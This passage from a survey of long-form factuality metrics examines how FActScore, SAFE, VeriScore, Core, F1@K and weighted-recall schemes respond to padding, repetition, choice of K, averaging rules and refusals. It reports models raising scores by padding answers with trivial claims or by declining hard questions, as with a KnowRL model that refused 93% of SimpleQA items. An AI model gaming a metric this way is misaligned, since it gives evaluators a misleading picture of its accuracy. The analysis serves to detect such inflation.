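Padding can also raise scores that don't depend on counting claims. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to summaries. For several specialized models that rate a whole summary against its source, this raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting real errors did. In one hand-picked example, the phrase raised the MiniCheck score of a claim about water having "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49. Dilution can't explain these increases because the models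 don't count claims. They seem to respond to wording that often appears in accurate summaries. When GPT-4o mini was prompted to judge the summaries directly, the phrases hardly changed its ratings.

### How Core selects claims

Core works between the decomposer and the verifier. It takes the full list of claims and passes on only the ones it selects, so it can be added to FActScore, SAFE or any similar method.

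It first uses an entailment model, which predicts whether one statement implies another. The model compares each claim with its source sentence, to find unsupported claims that the decomposer added, and with every other claim, to find repetitions.

Core then gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is to someone who knows only obvious things about the subject. For biographies, the list of obvious claims has nine entries, including that the subject is a person, exists, breathes and has some abilities. If H is this list, the weight of claim c is

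$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \left[-\log P(c \mid h)\right]$$

A second model estimates the probabilities. Because Core takes the minimum, a claim gets a low weight if any one entry on the list makes it likely. Core also subtracts a small constant from every weight, so the most obvious claims get negative weights.

Finally, Core chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight. Let x be 1 for a claim that it keeps and 0 for one that it drops. The problem is then to

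$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ implies claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

Another constraint sets a minimum share of the selected claims that must follow from their original sentences. This is an integer program, a problem in which every variable is a whole number, and standard software can solve it. Core leaves out claims with negative weights because they would lower the total. It can also set the weight of claims from off-topic sentences to zero.

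Jiang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two short sentences that describe Adil Rami as a professional football player, a centre-forward and part of a squad. The decomposer extracts nine claims, including "Adil Rami is a football player" three times and "Adil Rami plays football" twice. Only the claim about his position is false, because he is a defender, so the text scores 8 of 9, or 89%. Core keeps only the claims that he is a professional, a football player, a centre-forward and a member of a squad, which lowers the score to 3 of 4, or 75%.

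The weights matter most when some claims contain others. A decomposer might extract "Michael Collins was a pilot" along with longer versions that add the command module, the Apollo 11 mission and the year 1969. Each longer version implies the shorter ones, so Core can keep only one of them. It might keep the shortest if the weights are equal, but should keep the longest if they are based on surprisal.

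This also stops writers from raising their score by covering every possibility. If a text claims that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, exactly one of the two claims is true, so the text scores 50%. If the decomposer also extracts the combined claim that the coin landed both heads and tails, Core selects it over the two separate claims because it is so improbable. The combined claim is false, so the text scores zero.

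Core uses the weights only to choose claims, then counts the chosen claims equally. It therefore lacks the advantage of a score that uses surprisal weights throughout, where the total weight stays the same however the text is split. Someone could still pad a footballer's biography with the dates of minor matches. None of these claims implies another or follows from the list of obvious claims, so each would count as much as the statement that he won the World Cup.

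### Scores before and after Core

Jiang and colleagues tested Core with three ways of computing factual precision and in four subject areas. The table gives Mistral's scores before and after filtering.

| Subject and method | Ordinary answers | Uninformative answers | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% → 49.6% | 83.0% → 36.2% | 78.0% → 21.9% |
| Biographies, FActScore with the Russell/Davidson prompt | 53.9% → 48.3% | 75.9% → 43.6% | 78.1% → 26.0% |
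| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% → 61.3% | 84.8% → 29.6% | 80.6% → 14.5% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% → 79.7% | 88.7% → 40.4% | 87.9% → 26.4% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% → 78.3% | 86.7% → 53.7% | 84.9% → 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% → 71.3% | 83.6% → 4.2% | 87.3% → 1.8% |

Filtering moves the ordinary answers from the lowest score in every row to the highest. The FActScore of GPT-2's uninformative biographies falls from 82.2% to 0.7%. In the test with deliberate errors, the corrupted summaries never score higher than the clean answers with Core, however many sentences the team adds. The choice of entailment model seems to matter little, since scores of ordinary biographies with three different models correlate at 0.98 or higher.

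Even without Core, padding barely raised scores in medicine, because ordinary medical answers already scored 83.4%, close to the share of padding that the verifier accepted.

The 12-point fall for ordinary medical answers is harder to interpret. Ordinary answers in the other rows lose between 0.4 and 5.6 points. Medical answers may contain many easy truths that inflated the score, in which case 71.3% is the better figure. But Core may also have removed useful claims, or replaced several short claims with a longer one that failed because of a single detail. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the scores moved in the right direction but did not compare them with human judgments, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

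Huang and colleagues give some reason to suspect that Core removes useful claims. They applied it to the claims that their decomposer, MedScore, extracted from medical answers, and two annotators checked the claims from three answers by hand.

| | MedScore | MedScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 39 | 26 |
| Valid claims | 28 | 19 |
| Claims that no reference work could settle | 6 | 4 |
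| Claims missing a condition or other detail | 4 | 3 |
| Repeated claims | 2 | 0 |

Core removed both repeated claims, but also about a third of the valid ones. The share of valid claims rose only from 72% to 73%. Across all 300 answers, the average number of claims fell from 13.6 to 8.2. In a second collection, made up of shorter answers by ordinary Yahoo! Answers users, the share of answers with no claims rose from 10% to 27%. Huang and colleagues conclude that Core cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones.

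This conclusion is a little harsh. The test was run with the informativeness weights switched off, so it covered only the removal of repeated and unfaithful claims. Core also was not designed to recognize a missing condition or a remark that nobody can check. Some of the nine valid claims may have been redundant in Core's sense, meaning that another claim implied them. Others may have failed the check against the original sentence because MedScore had added context from elsewhere in the answer. Three answers are too few to tell how common each cause was, but anyone who combines a filter with a new decomposer should read the claims the filter removes.

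### Padding in ordinary answers

In 2024, off-topic claims looked like a minor problem. The paper that introduced SAFE justifies the method's relevance check with the example of an answer about the Eiffel Tower that mentions the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues saw nothing like this in their experiments. In their sample, the claims that the check correctly removed were either tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or not claims at all. The check also wrongly removed the castle's construction dates from an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), which presents a later scoring method, calls the check unnecessary, partly because of these results.

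Amatya and colleagues found in October 2026 that the problem persists. For example, VeriScore accepted three of the bare song titles mentioned earlier in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith. In another biography, it counted "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" as supported twice, once with "a" and once with "an".

In a third example, a model wrote that it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then said that garden designers in general consider the climate and soil type and aim for a particular look. VeriScore marked these claims as supported, so an answer with no facts about Suarez could still get a high score. A model trained with the same method wrote a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa that was mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

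Such filler claims were common. For each training method that produced long answers, between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained at least one. By contrast, Kartáč and colleagues found an uninformative claim in only one of the claim lists for 120 short passages from veterinary answers. Models may write more filler when they know little about the subject, as in the Suarez example, and many of the people in FActScore's prompts are obscure.

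Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt, then computed precision with and without the irrelevant claims. They did this for the biographies and for about 250 general factual questions. The table leaves out the FAITH method because its answers were only a few words long.

| Model | Biographies | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 35.1% → 28.3% | 61.8% → 49.1% |
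| FLAME | 33.8% → 29.4% | 62.1% → 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% → 28.4% | 59.8% → 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% → 23.7% | 58.2% → 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% → 30.1% | 62.4% → 47.1% |

Filtering lowers precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions. On biographies, the base model loses the most, so training for factuality is not the only source of filler. Filtering can also change the ranking. FactGRPO drops from first to joint last on general questions, although the long-answer models score close together there both before and after filtering.

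The size of the drops depends on what happens to T. Suppose 12 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, but 4 of those 12 are off-topic.

| Treatment of the off-topic claims | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as supported | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Remove them from both S and T | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Remove them from S only | 8 of 20 (40%) |

Removing padding from both S and T undoes dilution exactly, but removing it only from S counts each true but off-topic claim as an error. The averages that Amatya and colleagues report fit the second calculation much better. For the base model on general questions, for example, the filter removed an average of 4.0 supported claims from answers with 29.4 claims. If T stays the same, that lowers the score by nearly 14 points, close to the reported drop of 12.7. Removing the same claims from T as well would have lowered it by only about 5 points.

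Both calculations are legitimate, but they measure different things. Removing off-topic claims from both S and T measures how accurate the relevant part of an answer is. Removing them from S alone measures how much of the answer is both true and relevant, so a low result doesn't mean that the model made more mistakes. Published scores should be accompanied by a statement of which calculation was used.

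Almost all of the filter's mistakes are removals of claims it should have kept. Where the two annotators in the 300-claim audit agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The reported drops are therefore upper bounds. If the 55% rate also holds for supported claims alone, the true drops would be roughly 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on general questions. Even these estimates may be too high, because the annotators were told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure.

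Wrongly removing a supported claim lowers the score more when T stays the same. If a filter mistakenly removes one relevant, supported claim from an answer with 12 of 20 claims supported, the score falls from 60% to 58% (11 of 19) when the claim is subtracted from both S and T, and to 55% (11 of 20) when it is subtracted only from S.

### What each filter wrongly removes

Deduplication, informativeness weights and relevance checks catch different kinds of padding, and each can remove claims that should count.

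| Filter | Padding it catches | Padding it misses | What it can wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Twenty wordings of one nationality | A truism that appears once | The true part of a claim that is false as a whole |
| Informativeness | "She has weight" | Facts about garden designers | Obvious but important advice |
| Relevance | Facts about garden designers | Repeated or trivial facts about the right person | Background that helps to answer the question |

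Deduplication is the easiest step to justify, because readers learn nothing new from a second copy of a claim. Matching the exact text, as Liu and colleagues do in TriQua, is the safest method, but it would miss two claims that differ only in "a" versus "an". An entailment model catches such pairs, but it also treats a short claim as a repeat of any longer claim that implies it, which can remove partial credit.

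In the earlier example about John Nash, a wrong year for his degrees made only one of FActScore's nine claims false, for a score of 89%. If a filter kept only the most detailed claim in each of the two groups of overlapping claims, the same error would lower the score to 1 of 2, or 50%. Splitting the sentence into details that don't overlap would avoid the repetition without this drop in the score.

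Informativeness weights depend on the list of obvious claims, and Core's list for biographies is questionable. Its nine entries include the claims that the subject is famous and that the subject is a star. Many people with a Wikipedia article are neither. If a model wrongly describes an obscure civil servant as famous, Core is likely to drop the claim before anyone checks it, in which case the error doesn't lower the model's score.

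A predictable claim can also be the most important one in an answer. "Call a doctor if the pain gets worse" is easy to predict, but a medical answer without it could be dangerous. Informativeness weights are therefore better suited to biographies than to advice. Restricting the list to claims that are true of everyone, such as that the person exists, would lose fewer important claims and still catch the most obvious padding.

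Of these filters, only relevance checks deal with the garden designers, but people disagree about relevance more than about repetition. Amatya and colleagues' two annotators gave the same relevance label to 84% of claims. Under their instructions, any fact about a person's life, family or work was relevant, and facts mainly about a related person, place or organization were irrelevant. A sentence explaining what an unfamiliar prize is for would therefore be labeled irrelevant, even if a reader needs it to understand why winning the prize mattered.

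For biographies and similar texts, a cautious approach is to remove non-claims and close repetitions from both S and T, and to report relevance separately. When a filter has to decide on relevance, most of the checking should focus on the claims it removes, because Amatya and colleagues found nearly all the mistakes there. Checking fifty removed claims from each model would be enough to reveal an error rate near 45%. It could also show whether the filter wrongly removes more claims written in one model's style than in another's, which would distort a ranking even if the average error rate looked acceptable.

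## Crediting completeness and importance

Padding an answer with safe claims raises its factual precision. Leaving out doubtful claims does too, and takes less effort. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model can get one fact right much more easily than fifty, yet either answer scores 100% if it contains no errors.

FAITH has the highest precision of the models that Amatya and colleagues compared, at 37.4%, but each of its biographies is one very short sentence, with 0.4 supported claims on average. The untrained base model has a precision of 35.1%, with 12 supported claims per biography. F1@20, which also takes completeness into account, is 3.7% for FAITH, a trained model, and 37.0% for the base model.

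### A target of K supported claims

Measuring completeness directly would require a list of everything a good answer should contain. SAFE uses a number instead. K is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete, and the recall term and combined score are

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad\qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

where P is factual precision, S/T. An answer with no supported claims scores zero. Substituting S/T for P gives a simpler form:

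$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K} \ \text{ if } S \le K, \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+S} \ \text{ if } S > K$$

F1@K rewards guessing while S is below K. An extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For example, an answer that scores 40% gains, on average, from any claim with a more than 20% chance of being supported. Once S exceeds K, an extra claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's existing claims are on average.

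The choice of K can also determine which of two answers scores higher. Suppose a short answer has 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and a long one has 40 claims, 24 of them supported.

| K | Short answer (9 of 10) | Long answer (24 of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 86% | 75% |
| 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 20 | 60% | 75% |
| 32 | 43% | 67% |

The short answer scores higher at every K below 14, and the long one at every K above it. Both ranges are realistic, since Song and colleagues used a K of 11 for ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and 32 for LongFact.

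### Where K comes from

Ideally, K would reflect how much detail the question requires. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models being compared, calculated separately for each type of question. K therefore measures how much those models tend to write.

If an answer has exactly K claims, its recall equals its precision, so F1@K is S/T. An answer with fewer claims scores below its precision, and one with more claims scores above it unless its precision is perfect. F1@K thus depends partly on how long an answer is compared with those of the other models in the study. In Song and colleagues' results, one version of GPT-3.5 wrote 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, while another wrote about 9 and scored 43.5. They attribute the gap to recall, and note that the metric penalizes short, direct answers when other models add unrequested background.

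Amatya and colleagues scored one set of biographies with five values of K. Each value was the median from a different pool of models they had scored in the study.

| Pool that set K | K | Base model | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 44.2% | 46.4% | 16.4% |
| Ten models | 14 | 39.8% | 43.0% | 6.8% |
| Nine models | 20 | 37.1% | 39.9% | 4.9% |
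| Six runs | 23 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 4.3% |
| One model alone | 29 | 33.1% | 34.7% | 3.4% |

Every row uses the same biographies and the same verdicts on their claims. The base model scores 11 points higher in the first row than in the last because the FAITH models' nearly empty answers pull the median down to 5, which makes every other model look more complete. By comparison, FactGRPO never leads the base model by more than about three points.

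The models stay in the same order throughout, probably because all of them except FAITH write biographies of similar length. Statistical significance is less stable. When Amatya and colleagues added a second FactGRPO run to their pool, the median for biographies rose to 23, and FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared. They kept K at 20 so that a single run could not change every other model's score.

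The right value of K also depends on the decomposer. If a new decomposer doubles every count, including S and T, recalculating K doubles it too, so F1@K stays the same. But if K is a fixed number, such as the 100 used in FactAlign, the score changes with the decomposer. An answer with 46 claims, 31 of them supported, scores 42% at K = 100. If a decomposer split every claim in two and both halves kept the original verdict, the same answer would score 65%.

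Chen and colleagues avoid K by reporting precision and the detail level, S, side by side. They doubt that a median claim count indicates how many claims a complete answer needs, and call K a "semi-arbitrary constant". (They also object that recall can exceed 1, but the cap in the formula prevents this.)

Reporting precision and the number of supported claims separately leaves some comparisons open. On average over six test sets, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both. QwQ-32B had lower precision than Qwen 2.5 32B, 38.3% against 51.4%, but more supported claims, 27.3 against 21.9, so readers have to decide which model they prefer. With F1@K, the choice of K would decide which model scores higher, and few readers of a results table will think to question that choice. The number of supported claims, S, still does not measure completeness, because it depends on the decomposer and rises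 with padding.

### Weighting facts by how many references include them

The alternative to K is to list the facts an answer should contain. *LongRecall* (2025) defines recall as the share of these reference facts that one or more claims in the answer cover. This is hard to check because claims can cover a fact jointly, and an answer with 20 claims has more than a million possible combinations of claims. For example, "He was born in 1910" and "he died at fifty" together cover a death in about 1960, though neither does alone.

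Evaluators can also give some facts on a list more weight than others. Researchers in automatic summarization have done this since 2004 with the Pyramid method. Several people summarize the same text, and each piece of content is weighted by how many summaries include it. The few points that everyone mentions form the top of the pyramid, and the many that only one person mentions form the base.

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, apply the idea to factuality, with language models in place of the human writers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question, and a decomposer splits their answers into claims and merges the duplicates. A claim gets a weight of 4 if all three models make it, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. If wᵢ is the weight of claim i, and sᵢ is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 otherwise, weighted precision is

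$$P_w = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_T s_T}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_T}$$

Weighted recall divides the same numerator by the total weight of the merged list. On LongFact, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest weighted precision of nine models (90.8%) but the lowest recall (24.9%), and it finished last on the combined score.

Agreement between references is a sensible guide to which omissions matter, but it works less well for errors, because a false claim about the main point will usually match none of the reference answers. Suppose an answer makes one false key claim and three true minor claims, each with a weight of 2. If the key claim had a weight of 4, the answer would score 6 of 10, or 60%. But if the key claim gets a weight of 1 because none of the three models made it, the answer scores 6 of 7, or 86%. Without weights, it would score 75%. Weights meant to increase the penalty for serious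 errors can therefore reduce it, unless the scheme matches claims by the question they answer.

Ning and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 between their combined score and human ratings of answers to 50 questions. The reported significance level is consistent with a correlation calculated from nine data points, one per model. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.93. They give no correlation for an unweighted score, so we can't tell from this result whether the weights helped.

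### Errors in the key fact

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether factuality scores react to important errors. It uses 6,733 questions from six existing datasets, some open-ended, such as requests for a biography, and others with a single answer. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then produced two altered versions, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it changed. For example, the original answer to a question about Geronimo's tribe calls him a leader of the Apache. One altered version drops that sentence, and the other changes "Apache" to "Sioux".

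They then scored all three versions with FActScore and with their own metrics, VITAL. In VITAL, GPT-4o labels each claim vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. A false answer to the main question still counts as vital, which avoids the problem with weights based on agreement. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that are supported.

For recall, GPT-4o uses source documents to list "nuggets", pieces of information that a good answer should contain, and labels each one vital or okay. The table gives the results for questions with a single answer.

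| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| VITAL recall, vital nuggets | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers missing a vital nugget | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

FActScore barely changes when the answer is missing and falls by only six points when it is wrong, whereas VITAL precision falls by 24 points. Precision over the opening claims of the wrong answers is only around 60%, but the true details that follow raise the overall FActScore.

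Most of this difference comes from dividing by a smaller number of claims. The wrong answers contain about 22 claims on average, of which fewer than 5 are vital. A drop of 6 points across 22 claims and a drop of 24 points across 5 both amount to a little over one claim. So FActScore's verifier generally catches the error, but FActScore gives it no more weight than a mistake about a minor detail, such as the tempo of a song.

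The stricter measure, which flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported, catches 90% of the wrong answers but also flags 45% of the originals. In an equal mix of original and wrong answers, about a third of the flagged ones would be originals. Some of those flags may be correct, because GPT-4o's original answers were not always right.

VITAL helps much less with open-ended questions. Changing the key fact lowers FActScore by 5 points and VITAL precision by 7. Removing the key fact raises the share of answers missing a vital nugget only from 87% to 91%, because nearly all the original answers already lack at least one of the ten or so vital nuggets. Wanner and colleagues note that a biography has no obvious most important fact. GPT-4o labelled 39% of the claims in answers to open-ended questions as vital, twice the share for single-answer questions.

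Even the single-answer results may be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o selected which fact to alter and later labeled which claims were vital, so the test partly measures how consistent GPT-4o's judgments are.

### Rating the facts that an answer should include

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the reference list by searching for documents about the question. They split these into facts with VeriScore's extraction method and merge near-duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. If r and s are the two ratings, the importance of a fact is

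$$\text{imp} = \alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s-1}{4}$$

where α and β set the balance between them. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. A fact rated 1 on both scales counts for nothing.

The relevance and salience ratings may overlap more than their definitions suggest. The prompt describes salience as how important a sentence is "for answering the query among all the sentences provided", which is close to relevance. Jafari and colleagues do not report a comparison with human ratings, so it is hard to know what the salience rating adds.

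They tested six models on biographies, LongFact questions and a third set of general writing requests called LongForm. These are the unweighted results for two of the models:

| Model | Biographies: precision, recall | LongFact: precision, recall | LongForm: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3%, 9.1% | 38.6%, 42.6% | 33.4%, 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1%, 10.9% | 28.6%, 44.4% | 24.5%, 8.3% |

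Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. This is true of LongForm, but three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact. The precision figures are also very low, probably because the verifier retrieved one set of documents for the whole question instead of searching separately for each claim. The reference lists average only 11 facts for a biography and 7 for a LongFact question, so recall depends heavily on which facts the search happened to find.

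Models covered a larger share of the list of facts when it was cut to the highest-ranked fact or the top five. They tended to include the most prominent fact even when they missed much of the rest. An answer can therefore cover the main points and still have low unweighted recall. Reporting recall for the top few facts alongside recall for the full list would show when this happens.

### Whether weights solve the counting problem

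Weights make a factuality score more sensitive to important errors, but the score still depends on how the decomposer splits the text. Suppose an answer has one key claim with a weight of 4 and six minor claims with a weight of 1 each. If only the key claim is false, the answer scores 6 of 10, or 60%. If the decomposer splits the key claim into two false claims and each gets a weight of 4, the answer scores 6 of 14, or 43%. The score stays at 60% only if the two claims share the original weight. Surprisal weights divide in this way, but they measure how unexpected a claim is, and an unexpected claim may not be important.

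None of the rating prompts in these studies tells the model to divide a weight among the parts of a fact that has been split into several claims. In one VITAL example, the question is who wrote Whitney Houston's song "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". The decomposer produces one claim for George Merrill and one for Shannon Rubicam, and GPT-4o labels both vital. "Merrill and Rubicam wrote the song" would have been a single vital claim. An answer that gets one of the two names wrong has a VITAL precision of 50% if each writer has a separate claim and 0% if one claim names both.

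The labels can also change when the answer does. In the version altered to name Diane Warren and David Foster as the writers, GPT-4o labels four claims vital. The two additional ones are that "the duo" wrote the song and that they wrote it specifically for Houston. GPT-4o had labelled the Houston claim only "okay" in the original answer. A verifier that cannot identify "the duo" could accept both claims, since a duo did write the song. The answer would then score 2 of 4, or 50%, even though both names are wrong. If only the two claims with names were vital, it would score zero.

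A reference list avoids this problem because its weights are set before anyone reads the answers, so every model that answers a question is scored with the same weights. The list still depends on how someone split the facts, but a bad split at least affects all the models through the same items.

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, go further with GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each question has a checklist with three tiers, each worth a fixed share of the score: 60% for content that a correct answer must contain, 30% for valuable additions and 10% for background. Splitting a background fact into ten checks cannot take weight away from the required content, because the background tier is still worth only 10%.

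Within a tier, every check counts equally, so the counting problem remains on a smaller scale. If the top tier has one check for the name of a dish and one for each of its five main ingredients, an answer that leaves out the name loses a sixth of the tier's credit, or 10 points of the total score. If a single check covered all five ingredients, the same answer would lose half the tier's credit, or 30 points.

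GAMUT also handles questions that have many acceptable answers. If a question asks which dishes use an ingredient and seven are listed, one top-tier check might require any two of them, and lower-tier checks give some credit for naming more. This measures completeness on such questions better than K does, because the threshold depends on the question and not on how much other models wrote.

Contradicting the checklist lowers a score much more than omitting something from it. An answer that meets three of the four checks in a tier scores 75% for that tier if it omits the fourth, but 20% if it contradicts it. A false statement about something that isn't on the checklist doesn't lower the score, so an answer could name two real dishes and three invented ones and lose no points. This kind of checklist therefore needs a measure of factual precision alongside it.

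Someone also has to decide what belongs in each tier. For GAMUT, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the checklists and human annotators revised them. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%. It may be the strongest of them, but it could also have had an advantage because the checklists were based on the points it had selected as important.

How much these choices matter depends on the question. When a question has a single answer, people will mostly agree on the key fact, and an evaluator can grade that fact separately and report factual precision for the rest. In medicine, claims can be weighted by potential harm, which does not depend on what the user asked. Kartáč and colleagues weight veterinary claims this way. A biography has no comparable standard, because a historian may care most about the dates and a film fan about the films. Wanner and colleagues leave open how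 to set such weights, but suggest that the weights would have to match users' preferences and might vary with the topic.

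## Averaging over answers and reporting the result

A test set usually contains hundreds of answers, each with its own S and T, and a published score combines them into one number. Averaging the answers' precisions gives every answer equal weight, while pooling, which divides all the supported claims by all the claims, weights every claim equally. If one answer has 9 of 10 claims supported (90%) and another has 10 of 40 (25%), the average is 57.5%, but the pooled score is 19 of 50, or 38%.

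### Why the two averages differ

As with sentences within one text, the pooled score is higher than the average if answers with more claims tend to be more accurate, and lower if they tend to be less accurate.

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, the precision of biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500 words. If a test set had equal numbers of 100-word and 500-word biographies, and the long ones had five times as many claims, averaging precision over the biographies would give 92.5%, while pooling all the claims would give about 91.2%.

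The biographies that Amatya and colleagues scored show the opposite pattern. Their untrained base model averages 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6 per biography, a pooled precision of about 43%, but they report a mean precision of 35.1%. The table compares the base model with the four trained models that also write long answers. The pooled scores are calculated from the published claim counts.

| Model | Supported claims | All claims | Pooled precision | Mean precision |
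|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.0 | 27.6 | 43% | 35.1% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 27.1 | 43% | 34.3% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 25.4 | 40% | 34.2% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 23.5 | 45% | 33.8% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 29.8 | 38% | 28.1% |

FLAME ranks fourth by mean precision and first by pooled precision, so the averaging rule can determine first place in a table. Because the top four are close together on both measures, this is not evidence that FLAME is better.

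Part of the eight-point gap for the base model probably arises because some people in the prompts are better known than others. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. If a model also writes less about obscure people, its short biographies will be its least accurate. Answers with no claims widen the gap too, because Amatya and colleagues give them a precision of zero, which lowers the mean but leaves the pooled score unchanged. These answers alone would explain the whole gap if they made up about a fifth of the biographies.

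The right average depends on what the reader wants to know. The mean is more useful to someone who asks a model one question, because they care about the typical answer. Someone who collects a model's claims in a database should use the pooled score, which reflects the typical claim. A drawback of the mean is that an answer with a single claim scores either 0% or 100% and counts as much as an answer with forty. Pooling lets a model improve its score by writing at length about easy subjects.

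Published descriptions are not always clear about the rule. Lage and Ostermann describe FActScore as the number of supported claims divided by the total number generated, which suggests pooling, but the original definition and code average over answers. *TaxoBench (2026)*, which tests how well AI research agents find the papers that experts included in surveys, reports pooled recall and averaged precision in the same results table. Its appendix confirms the recall rule by comparing six candidate definitions with the published figures. The choice mattered little there, since averaging recall over surveys would have raised it by 0.5 to 1.7 points and left the agents in the same order.

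The overall F1@K also depends on when the averaging is done. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning (2025)* calculates F1@K for each response and then averages the scores, as VeriScore does. Taking the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall instead never gives a lower result and usually gives a higher one. For the base model's biographies, it would give 40.3% instead of the reported 37.0%.

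### Refusals and empty answers

Because FActScore leaves out refused prompts, a model can raise its score by refusing the hard ones. On the human-checked biographies, ChatGPT scores 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%, but ChatGPT refused 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If refusals counted as zero, the scores would be 50.0% and 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink from about 16 points to about 8.

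How refusals are scored can also change a ranking. In the results that Min (2023) published with the FActScore code, Vicuna 13B scores 46.6% and Alpaca 7B scores 39.7%. Vicuna answered 76.6% of the prompts, while Alpaca answered all of them. Counting refusals as zeros would lower Vicuna's score to 35.7%, below Alpaca's.

Counting a refusal as zero is not neutral either, because it treats "I don't know" as no better than an invented biography, even though many users would prefer the refusal. Publishing the refusal rate alongside the score, as Min and colleagues recommend, lets readers apply whatever penalty they think is right.

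Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested the released version of KnowRL on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They used the KnowRL designers' rule of leaving refusals out of the accuracy figure. Accuracy rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after it, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two because the trained model declined 93% of the questions, while the original declined only 10%.

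A program also has to recognize refusals before it can leave them out. FActScore's code has refusal detection switched off by default. Its generic detector flags answers that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain the words "provide more". An answer that begins "I'm not familiar with this person" can therefore be treated as a biography. The detector would also count a real biography as a refusal if it mentioned a politician's promise to "provide more housing". Min advises users to write a detector suited to their own model.

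Some answers yield no claims even though they are not refusals. FActScore's code drops them from the average, while Amatya and colleagues score them as zero. The choice hardly matters for models that always write several paragraphs, but it greatly changes the result for FAITH, whose answers are often a single word. On general factual questions, FAITH's precision is 10.1% if answers without claims count as zero and 78.1% if they are dropped. The ratio implies that only about one answer in eight contained any claim. Both figures are correct, but reporting only 78.1% would make FAITH look like the most accurate model in the study.

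### The penalty for short answers

The FActScore code also reduces the score of any answer with few claims. The formula is in the code but not in the original paper. With a threshold γ, which is 10 by default, the score of an answer is

$$\frac{S}{T} \times e^{\,1-\gamma/T} \ \text{ if } T \le \gamma, \qquad \frac{S}{T} \ \text{ if } T > \gamma$$

The penalty is steep, as the scores of answers without a single error show:

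| Claims, all supported | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.01% |

An answer with five claims, all correct, scores lower than one with eleven claims, of which five are correct (45%). Together, the two rules also favor writing nothing about someone over writing one true sentence. The sentence scores almost zero, but the code drops an empty answer, so it doesn't lower the average.

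Ten claims correspond to about two sentences, and Min expects the penalty not to change most rankings unless some models usually write very short answers. But the penalty depends on the decomposer. A short biography that one decomposer splits into ten claims and another into five would score 100% with the first and 37% with the second. The code returns the score with and without the penalty, so there is little reason not to publish both. Setting γ to 0 turns the penalty off.

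### Checking 300 claims by hand

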